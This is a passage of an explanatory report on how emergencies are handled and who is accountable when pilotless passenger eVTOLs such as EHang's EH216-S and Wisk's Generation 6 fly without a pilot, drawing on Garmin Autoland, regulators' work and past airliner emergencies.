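# Pilotless passenger aircraft in emergencies: who decides and who is accountable

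## What is a pilotless passenger aircraft, and what did the pilot do in an emergency?

A pilotless passenger aircraft carries people with no pilot on board. Software flies it, usually along a route that staff have loaded in advance. In the designs furthest along in development, a person on the ground watches and can step in. These designs are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, and their makers intend them for short trips and sightseeing. The EH216-S, a two-seater from the Chinese company EHang, carries passengers in trial operations at two sites in China. The Generation 6, a four-seater from the American company Wisk Aero, is in flight tests.

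Suppose an EH216-S is a hundred metres above a city, with two passengers in the cabin, when one of its motors stops. The aircraft has 16 propellers on eight arms, according to CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, so others remain to hold it up. In a helicopter, the pilot would notice the fault, work out whether it was limited to one motor or the start of something worse, decide whether to carry on or land, find a place to land, warn other aircraft, and tell the frightened passengers what was happening. Neither passenger in the EH216-S can fly, so software or someone outside the aircraft has to do these things.

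### What a pilot does when something breaks

Flying instructors teach pilots to "aviate, navigate, communicate", in that order of priority. The pilot should first keep the aircraft under control, then decide where it is going, then talk. A pilot on board does these jobs more or less at once.

The pilot first has to notice that something is wrong. A warning light may indicate the fault, but pilots also notice problems that the aircraft has no sensor for, such as a vibration through the seat, a smell of hot insulation or a change in the sound of an engine. The pilot then compares instruments, discards any reading that makes no sense, runs a checklist and works out what has failed and what may fail next. The pilot must also keep flying the aircraft throughout, and a damaged aircraft may respond to the controls in ways the pilot has never felt before.

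The pilot judges where to land by considering how far the aircraft can still fly, the wind, the obstacles and the people below. An empty car park nearby may be a better choice than a helipad two kilometres farther on. The pilot also declares the emergency by radio. An air traffic controller can then move other traffic away, pass on the weather and alert the fire service, but cannot fly the aircraft. The pilot or a cabin crew member tells passengers to brace and, after landing, how to get out.

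Afterward, the pilot is accountable for the result. The *pilot in command* is the person with final authority over the safe conduct of a flight and legal responsibility for it.

One pilot, or two sitting side by side, did all of this. They could act on a diagnosis without first sending it elsewhere, and whoever chose the landing site could see it through the window. The pilots also risked dying in the same crash as the passengers. Without a pilot, all of these jobs still have to be done, but they are divided among parties who may not have the same information.

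### Three arrangements without a pilot on board

The word "pilotless" covers three quite different arrangements.

A person on the ground may fly the aircraft by remote control. That person still diagnoses problems and steers, but every instrument reading must be sent to the ground and every command sent back to the aircraft.

Under supervised flight, software keeps the aircraft stable and follows the route while a person monitors it and can intervene, for instance by ordering a diversion or an immediate landing. The industry calls this person a *remote supervisor*. The law usually treats this person as a *remote pilot*, meaning someone not on board who is responsible for a flight and can intervene in it, even if software does the flying. EHang and Wisk have both chosen supervised flight. EHang's management described fixed, preset routes, automated fleet dispatching and centralised monitoring,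 according to AllMind's machine transcript, *EH Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. Wisk says it designed the Generation 6 to be overseen by a person on the ground, as Ryan reports in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing*.

The remaining possibility is a flight in which no remote pilot can intervene. UK law reserves the term *autonomous operation* for this case, but companies also apply "autonomous" to aircraft that have a supervisor. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, has discussed a new legal role for such flights, a *flight supervisor* who would have duties but no power to intervene in flight.

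In outline, the pilot's jobs pass to the following parties.

| Job in an emergency | A person on the ground flies | Software flies, a person can intervene | Nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Remote pilot, from sensor data sent to the ground | Onboard software, with an alert to the remote supervisor | Onboard software |
| Diagnose it | Remote pilot | Onboard software, with the supervisor as a second opinion if time allows | Onboard software |
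| Fly the aircraft | Remote pilot | Onboard software | Onboard software |
| Choose where to land | Remote pilot | Onboard software, unless the supervisor overrides it | Onboard software |
| Talk to controllers | Remote pilot | Remote supervisor | Ground staff or automatic messages |
| Direct the cabin | Ground staff, by voice link | Ground staff by voice link, or recorded announcements | Recorded announcements, or ground staff if a voice link exists |
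| Answer for the result | Remote pilot and the company running the flight | The same, with more weight on whoever designed the software | The companies that built and ran the aircraft, and perhaps a flight supervisor |

When the motor stops over the city in a supervised aircraft, software acts first. It detects the fault, increases the other motors' thrust to compensate, and chooses whether to continue, divert or land at once. Engineers call the functions that detect a failure and make this choice *contingency management*. The supervisor sees an alert, perhaps after the aircraft has begun to turn, and has to decide whether to intervene.

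Much of the decision-making also happens earlier with a pilotless aircraft. A pilot chooses a landing place during the emergency, while able to see possible sites such as a car park. For a pilotless aircraft, a route planner chooses emergency landing places weeks before the flight, and an engineer writes the rule for selecting among them even earlier. The planner and engineer have time to think and test that a pilot in an emergency doesn't have, but they have to guess what the emergency will be.

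A supervised aircraft can become autonomous during a flight. If its connection to the ground fails, nobody can intervene unless the connection returns, so its software must be able to finish the flight alone.

### The control link, the ground station and the operator

That connection is the *control link*, or C2 link (for command and control). It carries commands to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back to the ground by radio or satellite. If the link fails for longer than a set time, the aircraft enters a *lost link* state and follows a preset procedure. Even a working link has some *latency*, the delay between an event on board and the effect of a response from the ground.

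Regulators have to approve the ground control station and data links along with the airframe. In a paper for ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) defined the EH216-S system as the aircraft, the ground control station and the data links together. It wrote special conditions for the design, with separate parts on the remote crew's interface, the links and the ground station.

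The ground station serves as the cockpit. The CAAC's original *Type Certificate Data Sheet* for the EH216-S listed two control computers and a backup power supply, and required the computer batteries and the backup to be at least half charged before take-off. A power cut at the ground station can therefore affect flight safety. The data sheet also set a minimum remote crew of two, with observers as needed. EHang planned to carry one passenger at a time on its first sightseeing flights, taking off from and landing on the same pad, according to MarketBeat's summary of a March 2026 investor call. Those flights would need more people on the ground than in the air.

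The *operator* is the company or person that runs the flight and holds the authorisation for it, not the individual at the controls. The EH216-S has two operators, EHang General Aviation in Guangzhou and Heyi Aviation in Hefei, which some English-language reports call Hey Airlines. The Guangzhou company is a subsidiary of EHang. The Hefei company is a joint venture between EHang and the city's commission for state-owned assets, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). EHang (2026) reported in its August results that it had connected its flight-management platform to the Hefei government's flight service system. An accident in Hefei would therefore involve EHang as the aircraft's manufacturer, a part-owner of the operator and a supplier to the public body that oversees the airspace.

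### What China has approved

The CAAC accepted EHang's application for a *type certificate*, a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, in January 2021 and issued the certificate in October 2023. A production certificate and a standard airworthiness certificate followed, and the two operators received their operator certificates in March 2025. In a report for China's National Business Daily, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 吴 (2026) notes that EHang was the first eVTOL company in China to hold all four types of certificate.

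The aircraft is approved for less than the company advertises. CGTN repeated the company's figures of a 30-kilometre range and speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. In the data sheet, 130 is the maximum design speed and 90 is the maximum permitted in level flight. The maximum take-off weight is 620 kilograms and the ceiling is 120 metres above the ground. The aircraft may fly only in daylight, in segregated and uncontrolled airspace, and over sparsely populated areas, according to Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026), a brief summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

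Through these limits, the present Chinese rules are meant to prevent a motor failure over a city. The limits also reduce the communication with air traffic control that a pilot used to handle, because no controller separates aircraft in uncontrolled airspace. Instead, collisions are avoided by keeping other aircraft out of the area in advance. An air taxi network that crossed a city among helicopters and other air taxis would need that communication again.

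Few aircraft are cleared for commercial work. The reported figure is six out of more than 400 delivered, but it comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *EHang Posts First-Ever Quarterly Profit* (2026), which is weak evidence. The numbers in other reports are similarly small. EHang planned to start with six to ten aircraft, and in June 2026 it had four at the Hefei site and planned 14 flights a day, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*, a Vietnamese report on a proposed trial in Hanoi.

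Ground crews were also still working under temporary arrangements this year. In its March 2026 results, EHang (2026) said that the CAAC had increased the number of "specially authorized" ground crew and that the two organizations were still drafting a training standard for them.

### Have ticketed flights begun?

Passengers regularly fly on the EH216-S in trial operations, but according to public records up to late November 2026, the regulator has not given EHang the final approval it needs to sell tickets to the general public in China.

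The confusion is understandable. When the operator certificates were issued in 2025, Daleo's *China Approves Passenger Operations With Self-Flying Electric Aircraft*, in the American magazine *Flying*, reported that customers in both cities could now buy tickets. But in March 2026 EHang still had not started selling them. It expected to launch ticketed sightseeing that month at an introductory price of 299 yuan (a little over $40), and described the launch as a move from "internal trial run to commercial operations". The launch did not happen on schedule. In a June announcement about Hong Kong, EHang (2026) wrote of "routine commercial trial services", which could mean either a trial or a commercial service.

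Late that month a piloted light-sport aircraft had a serious accident in China. The accident had no connection with EHang, but regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude aviation, and EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, said the approval for Hefei had been delayed as a result. When a reporter from National Business Daily visited the Hefei site in mid-July, the public could reserve a flight experience through an app, but the site was still in trial operation and had no approval for formal ticket sales. Soha, citing Chinese reporters who went there in August, adds that most passengers were invited guests.

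In the main text of its 25 August results, EHang reports 17 months of "routine trial operations" and says the timing of passenger approvals is uncertain, but in the standard company description at the end, it describes the aircraft as "now commercially operated". The main text deserves more weight because EHang was giving investors unwelcome news there, and it withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year in the same document. On the call with analysts, management said it was waiting only for approval of public ticket sales.

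Later reports are consistent with this. In September an executive at EHang's Hefei branch told 闫 that the company had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city, and described them as preparation for a future commercial service. In late November *EHang Aktie*, published on the German investor site AktienCheck, still described regular paid passenger service in China as behind schedule.

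The Chinese flights are trials, though they carry passengers, several thousand of them in one city. EHang also quotes a much larger total of nearly 100,000 flights, but that covers the whole EH216 series in 23 countries and is not a count of passenger trips.

### Demonstrations outside China

EHang's flights abroad are mostly short demonstrations under special permission. The company reports that its EH216-S carried people near Mount Fuji in Japan in October 2025. At another demonstration, in Yamanashi Prefecture in November 2026, one passenger travelled 380 metres straight along a runway. The longer flight that day, 1,800 metres above a nearby river, had nobody on board, according to Africanews' *Japan*.

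Hong Kong admitted EHang and two local partners to a government trial scheme in June 2026, and the aircraft made its first public flight there on 28 August, at the Cyberport business park. *亿航智能EH216-S完成香港公开首飞*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported three days of public flights and continuing preparations for a commercial service, but did not mention passengers. EHang says that in November 2025 it flew people between points in central Doha with authorisation from Qatar's regulator. Those flights are much closer to the scenario of a motor failure over a city than anything the Chinese limits allow. In Thailand, the company was aiming for a commercial certificate before the end of 2026.

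### Wisk's Generation 6

Wisk is at an earlier stage, and its regulator has never certified an aircraft of this kind. The first Generation 6 began flying in mid-December 2025, and a second has since flown. On its first flight, the second aircraft took off vertically, hovered and performed chirp manoeuvres, in which engineers feed in control inputs of rising frequency to measure how the aircraft responds. When Ryan reported that flight, the programme had not yet made the change from hovering to flying on the wing, which an air taxi has to make on every trip.

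The aircraft has no type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Wisk's competitors Archer, Joby and Beta are putting piloted eVTOLs through FAA certification, which already requires a long series of tests. AIAA's *Autonomous Air Taxi Certification Emerges as New Regulatory Frontier* (2026) points out that Wisk has to show both that the same new kind of airframe is safe and that it can fly safely without a pilot.

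On 29 October 2026 Wisk opened a test landing pad at Hollister in California, where it plans to practise landing without GPS and navigating in very poor visibility. Under the test schedule that the city of Hollister filed in July, a Bell 206 helicopter with a pilot on board and Wisk's sensors attached goes first, through early 2027. Generation 6 aircraft are to follow with hover tests and then harder manoeuvres, in phases from late 2026 to early 2028. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) adds that Wisk had not said whether any aircraft had used the pad.

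Wisk is also a partner in the Texas Department of Transportation's project under the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, and it plans to give the programme data from Hollister. Archer, another partner in the Texas project, expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of the year. In October the FAA published draft design standards for landing sites, but it put off guidance for aircraft with no pilot on board until it has done more research. Until then, airport owners who expect such aircraft are to consult their local FAA office.

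No pilotless airliner carries passengers. Autopilots have long been able to fly most of a route and, at suitably equipped airports, land the aircraft, but there are pilots in the cockpit who can take over.

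## What does the aircraft do by itself when something fails?

When a motor stops on a pilotless aircraft, the onboard software must take much the same steps as a pilot would. It detects the fault, estimates how much control and energy remain, lists the landing sites still within reach, ranks them, flies to the best one and reports to ground control. It may have very little time. An object dropped from 120 metres, the EH216-S's ceiling, hits the ground in about five seconds.

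Jonathan Lovegren, who leads autonomy at Wisk, told Aviation Week that the company's aircraft will land automatically after a critical fault in its propulsion or flight systems. Wisk assumes that no human will respond quickly enough to help, and Lovegren said that relying on the remote supervisor to step in would add risk.

### From the fault to the landing

Software detects a fault by comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing. For example, a motor may stop while the flight computer is still commanding thrust, or the aircraft may roll without a command. Engineers have to decide how large a mismatch counts as a fault and how long it must last. If they set these thresholds too low, the aircraft will divert because of a gust or a noisy sensor, but if they set them too high, it will lose seconds it needs to respond to a real fault.

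The next step is to work out what the aircraft can still do. The EH216-S has no wing, so when a motor fails, the others draw more power and the battery runs down sooner. An aeroplane with a dead engine can glide. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner for that situation, tested on a simulated Cessna 182, a small single-engine aeroplane, over Washington, D.C. An aeroplane glides farthest at one particular speed, but with no engine or in changing wind, that speed leaves little margin before the wing stalls. The planner therefore aims for a speed midway between the best glide speed and the fastest speed at which the flaps may be out. This reduces the aircraft's range but makes it easier to control.

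The planner then ranks the candidate sites, in this case six airports, by a weighted sum:

U = 0.5R + 0.1W + 0.05D + 0.15C + 0.15M

R is higher the more height the aircraft has to spare for the distance it must cover. W is higher with a headwind, which shortens the landing, and D is higher for a long, wide runway. C is 1 if the airport has no commercial traffic and 0 if it has some, and M works the same way for military airfields. An airport with commercial traffic therefore loses 0.15, and it needs an R at least 0.3 higher to match an otherwise equal airport without it. Tekaslan and Atkins chose the weights themselves.

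Once it has a destination, the planner searches for a path that avoids busy air routes and crowded areas on the ground. The search took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered only the air routes. Finding the best possible path took minutes, so the planner uses a good path that it can find in time. The flight computer can then fly the plan immediately or offer a choice of plans to a pilot or someone at a ground station. It can also send the chosen plan by datalink to controllers and nearby aircraft.

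The planner also assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one site and that the wind is steady and known. Neither assumption is safe for an air taxi among tall buildings. At 120 metres, 2.9 seconds is also too long to wait if the aircraft is losing height quickly. An aircraft flying that low needs most of its plan worked out in advance, as a stored list of sites and paths for each stretch of the route, so that the software only has to look up the nearest one that still works.

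### Spare parts and simple monitors

None of this helps if the failure also disables the computer that does the ranking. Designers therefore duplicate the parts the aircraft cannot lose. With three sensors measuring the same thing, the software can discard a reading that disagrees with the other two.

Redundant flight computers protect an aircraft much less if a single fault can disable all of them. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 1,000 hours. If three of them fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a thousand, cubed, or one in a billion. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something the computers share, such as a software bug or a power supply, all three fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often. Separate power supplies and wiring reduce this problem, and some designers also have separate teams write different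 software for each computer.

Another protection is to put a simple program in charge of a complicated one. The complicated program flies the aircraft most of the time. The simple program, called a monitor, checks a few quantities such as height, speed and bank angle, and overrides the complicated program when a limit is near. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*, and an industry standard, ASTM F3269, covers it for aircraft.

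One version adjusts commands instead of taking over completely. Let h be the aircraft's height above the lowest safe height. The monitor limits the rate of descent to αh, where α is a constant the designers choose. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 100 metres above the lowest safe height may descend at up to 10 metres a second, and one 20 metres above it at up to 2. The aircraft's descent slows as it nears that height, and it never goes below it, whatever the complicated program commands. Mathematicians call h a control barrier function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter based on such functions that was installed on an F-16 test jet.

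A monitor of this kind appeals to regulators because its code may be short enough for people to check line by line. But the guarantee depends on the aircraft responding as the designers expected, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to stop its descent.

### How Garmin Autoland works

Garmin Autoland is already in service and performs most of these steps. The American avionics company Garmin developed it for small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. Regulators first approved it in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). It is an imperfect guide to air taxis because it normally takes over an aircraft that is working properly, while contingency software on an air taxi has to cope with one that is failing.

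A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with a button. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), it can also start by itself if the autopilot has had to level an unstable aircraft and hold it level for some time, if the pilot has done nothing for a long period, or if the cabin loses pressure. After a loss of pressure, a separate emergency descent mode first takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows if nobody has switched that mode off. Autoland waits up to ten seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic start, so that a pilot can cancel a false alarm. The pilot can also cancel it later by disconnecting the autopilot.

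False alarms happen. In September 2024, something struck a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, before the pilot landed the aircraft. A pilotless air taxi with a similar fault would have nobody on board to cancel the activation.

Autoland looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter. Garmin's engineers told Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, in 2019 that the software ranks the options in 0.8 seconds or less. It weights each consideration, including fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and whether the airport has a control tower. Garmin's test pilots reviewed the results, and the engineers took it as a sign of success when the pilots said they would have made the same choice. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the final weights. Piper asked for 5,000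 feet of runway for its M600 and accepted 4,500 if there was nothing better.

Some of Autoland's rules adapt sensibly to the situation. If the aircraft is already in heavier rain than Autoland would normally accept, the software relaxes the limit and continues, but still steers around bad weather ahead. Other rules are blunt. Autoland is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Once it has reached the start of the final approach, it will not go around, even if another aircraft is blocking the runway. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which describes the 2020 versions.

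The aircraft announces its plans by radio in a synthetic voice. First it sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday. Then it flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless there is high ground nearby, to give controllers time to move other aircraft. After that it states where it is, which runway it will land on and how many minutes remain until landing. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport it switches to the tower's frequency and repeats the message every 90 seconds. After landing it announces that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

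### The Colorado landing

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

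The pilots were not incapacitated. Buffalo River says they chose to leave Autoland engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning the crew could not keep some of its features on and switch off the rest.

Only part of the company's account has independent support. Another pilot in the area told AIN that he had heard a man on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure, which supports the claim that at least one pilot was conscious. The company is the only source for the claim that the pilots made a deliberate choice. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", according to ABC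 News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, was still deciding whether to investigate when AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* appeared.

Throughout the approach, Autoland falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation". The software cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is sitting and watching, and the only message it can send is that the pilot is incapacitated. Controllers treated the aircraft as one without a working radio. This did no harm, but a false message could matter in another emergency, for instance by sending an ambulance crew to deal with the wrong problem.

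*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that this was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026, evidently not counting the brief false starts at Austin. It is encouraging, but it is one landing with both pilots awake, and there is still no recorded case of Autoland landing an aircraft whose pilot was unable to.

### What controllers say

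Autoland announces its actions to controllers in advance, but it will not change its route at their request. It also cannot detect other aircraft. Most airliners have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs one pilot to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft get too close. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that Autoland will not respond to these instructions, so the other aircraft may have to reverse its manoeuvre.

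The international controllers' federation discussed systems of this kind at its conference in Bucharest in April 2026. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) supports them in principle, because they are likely to save lives, but controllers want to know what each aircraft is going to do. (The paper states that Autoland can follow TCAS instructions. The British and American regulators both say otherwise, and they are more likely to be right.)

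ICAO has no standard wording for an aircraft to announce that software has taken over, and no standard for what the aircraft should then do. Manufacturers have chosen different responses to a loss of cabin pressure. Some Dassault business jets turn 90 degrees to the left and descend to 15,000 feet, while an Airbus A350 may keep its heading or move about three nautical miles to the right of its planned route. A controller who has to clear the airspace below needs to know which of these the aircraft will do.

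Controllers also cannot ask the aircraft to repeat its message. The federation raised this with SOLO, an Airbus-led European research project on what should happen when an airliner's only pilot is incapacitated. The project's managers said they had not considered a "say again" function, and pointed out that the aircraft repeats its message several times within a few minutes, on both the active and the emergency frequency. But in many places controllers do not listen to the emergency frequency, and some cannot.

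SOLO's partners ran simulations at the end of 2025 in which controllers followed the situation well, though the federation called the conditions unrealistically perfect. The partners disagreed on how early to stop other traffic using the runway. The German team tried 25 nautical miles before the landing, and the Spanish team suggested 50. The project's advisory board had no firm answer on who is responsible for separating other aircraft from one that chooses its own path. The federation thinks controllers should move the other traffic and should not give the automated aircraft orders expecting it to obey. It adds that nobody should hold a controller responsible for a near miss caused by an unfamiliar system.

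This worked in Colorado. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway and told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed. But the tower had only one automated aircraft to deal with, and the King Air's broadcast gave the tower 19 minutes' notice. Air taxis fly short trips at low altitude, so an emergency landing could be over in a minute or two.

A remote supervisor might help here, since a person on the ground can at least answer questions. Controllers in the Spanish trials would not accept a flight with no working pilot unless the airline had someone on the ground to assist. But they worried that messages relayed through supervisors would be slow and prone to error.

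### People on board and people on the ground

Autoland chooses among airports, which have few bystanders near their runways. An air taxi over a city may have to choose between a smooth field with people in it and an empty site where the passengers are more likely to be hurt.

Drone researchers and regulators have spent years assessing the danger to bystanders. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) ranks a busy road as the worst place for a drone to come down, because even a controlled landing there can cause a crash that kills several people. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a European method that gives a small drone a ground-risk class of 1 over an area the operator controls and 8 over a crowd when it flies out of its pilot's sight. These scales help little when an air taxi must weigh the risk to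 its passengers against the risk to bystanders, because drones carry no passengers.

Suppose that an air taxi with four people on board can reach two sites. At site A each occupant has a 2% risk of death, and the landing would cause 0.1 expected deaths on the ground, for example through a one-in-ten chance of killing one person. At site B each occupant has a 10% risk and nobody is on the ground. The expected deaths are:

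- Site A: 4 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.18
- Site B: 4 × 0.10 = 0.40

If every death counts the same, the software should choose site A. If a death on the ground counts w times as much as an occupant's, site A scores 0.08 + 0.1w. This exceeds site B's 0.40 when w is more than 3.2, and the software should then choose B.

The result also depends on how many people are on board.

| People on board | Expected deaths at A | Expected deaths at B | Choice if all deaths count equally | Weight at which the choice changes |
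|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | B | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | A | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.40 | A | 3.2 |

So the software needs to take in how many seats are full and a good estimate of how many people are below. A population map gives only averages, and a car park that is empty at night may be full on a Saturday. If the true figure at site A were 0.33 expected deaths, not 0.1, B would be the better choice for four occupants even at equal weight.

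One can argue for giving deaths outside the aircraft a weight above 1, because passengers chose to fly and people in the park did not. The argument for a weight of 1 is that a death is equally bad wherever it happens, and that a weight above 3.2 in this example means accepting 0.32 more expected deaths in the cabin to avoid 0.1 outside it. A pilot on board makes a similar choice, but for one flight and without writing it down, whereas the weight an engineer writes into the software applies to every aircraft in the fleet.

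At present that engineer seems to decide, perhaps without noticing. Tekaslan and Atkins's planner counts the people under the flight path but has no separate weight for occupants against bystanders. They note that its score for conflict with air traffic also tends to be so much larger than its score for people below that the second score affects the route only when the traffic risk is negligible. This scaling is a reasonable simplification in a research planner, but in an air taxi it would amount to a decision about whose safety counts.

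The British and American notices on Autoland give no ratio for weighing harm to occupants against harm to bystanders, and it is unclear whether any regulator has set one. A regulator could start by requiring each manufacturer to state the ratio its software uses, including any ratio implied by how the software scores landing sites.

### One failure in a billion hours

Wisk is aiming for a failure probability of one in a billion, comparable to the standard for airliners, according to New Atlas' *Zero-pilot eVTOL pushes to achieve feat never done before*. In airliner certification, this usually means no more than one catastrophic failure (one that would destroy the aircraft) per billion flight hours.

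Nobody can show by test flying that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that rate, a company would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. EHang reports about 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei. If none of them had a catastrophic failure, they would show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,700 flights.

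Engineers therefore measure how often individual parts, such as motors and sensors, fail and use those rates to calculate the chance of a fatal combination, allowing for the shared causes described above. Ordinary software does not wear out, so they use different evidence for it. They write down exactly what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code.

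This is difficult for learned software, which gets its behaviour from examples. Nobody writes a requirement for each of the millions of numerical settings in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) noted in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators that such a system's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and may be hard to derive from requirements in the usual way. The system may also be sensitive to changes in its operating conditions. A landing-site detector trained on summer photographs might do worse over snow, and engineers could not find the problem by reading the code.

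A drone experiment suggests how much automated emergency landing still has to improve. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a model that interprets images and text chose where a drone should land in 20 urban scenarios. It landed safely in 15. Twice it landed on a highway, and twice on a rooftop crowded with ventilation equipment. In the remaining case it mistook pipes for birds, rejected a clear rooftop to protect them, and ran out of attempts. The experiment tested an idea, not a product for certification, and newer models may do better. But even 20 safe landings out of 20 would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

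A simple monitor could make learned software acceptable for some tasks. It can check speed and height exactly, and it can compare a proposed landing site with a map and reject every highway. But it can't easily check whether a rooftop is currently clear, because that requires the same image-reading ability as the software it is checking. Site selection from live images is therefore likely to remain one of the hardest parts to certify.

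Wisk avoids much of the problem. New Atlas describes the Generation 6's software as a set of fixed, rule-based procedures rather than "true AI", and regulators know how to examine fixed rules. But such software cannot handle situations that its rules do not cover.

### The regulators' work on AI in 2026

EASA sorts aviation AI into levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. Machine-learning software that handled an air taxi's emergencies would probably be Level 3, since the human supervisor may have no time to intervene.

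The agency has made more progress on the lower levels. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The agency's September paper did not list that second proposal among its publications.

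Guidance for Level 3 is in draft. In June 2026, EASA released a concept paper exploring operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA describes the paper as a basis for future rules. Among other questions, the agency suggests that regulators ask companies who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

The American position is less clear. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes software that stops learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn, and favours introducing AI in small steps. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not explain how a manufacturer can get a learned system approved. It is unclear how much of that work the FAA has done since.

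## Can it handle an emergency its designers did not foresee?

Pilots have sometimes saved lives after a failure that had no suitable written procedure, and this is the best argument for keeping a pilot on board. Wisk's rule-based software lacks this flexibility. Learned software might have it, but is hard to certify.

Official investigations of three airliner emergencies show what the crews contributed and how much they depended on time, luck and the aircraft's own computers.

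### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 3,000 feet (900 metres), soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The engines met the certification standard, which required the core of an engine that size to withstand a 2.5-pound bird, but the geese weighed about 8 pounds each. Airbus had written the checklist for a double engine failure assuming it would happen above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time. The crew got through about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines because nothing in the cockpit showed that the birds had damaged them too badly to restart.

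The captain's judgement and the flight computers' stall protection both contributed to the landing. He started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, before the checklist called for it. The NTSB concluded that this kept the computers in the mode that protects the aircraft from stalling. He needed that protection because he flew more slowly than he intended during the descent, which the investigators attributed partly to stress and workload.

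To find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, the NTSB had pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. When they turned towards an airport immediately, they landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs (five of seven on one LaGuardia runway, two of six on another, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey). But the pilots knew in advance what would fail. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do. The aircraft did not reach the runway in that run.

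One run is weak evidence. According to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus maintained that a return to LaGuardia was "technically feasible", but called the river landing the most appropriate decision. The success rate also leaves out one of the captain's reasons for not turning back. He said a turn towards LaGuardia would have been irrevocable, and the direct route crossed Manhattan. If he had misjudged the glide, he would have endangered people on the ground as well as his passengers.

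### United 232

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need a procedure.

The aircraft began to roll to the right and descend. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings levelled. Uneven thrust swings the nose sideways, the shape of the wings then makes the aircraft roll, and the roll turns it. An off-duty training pilot came forward from the cabin and worked the two remaining throttles, one in each hand.

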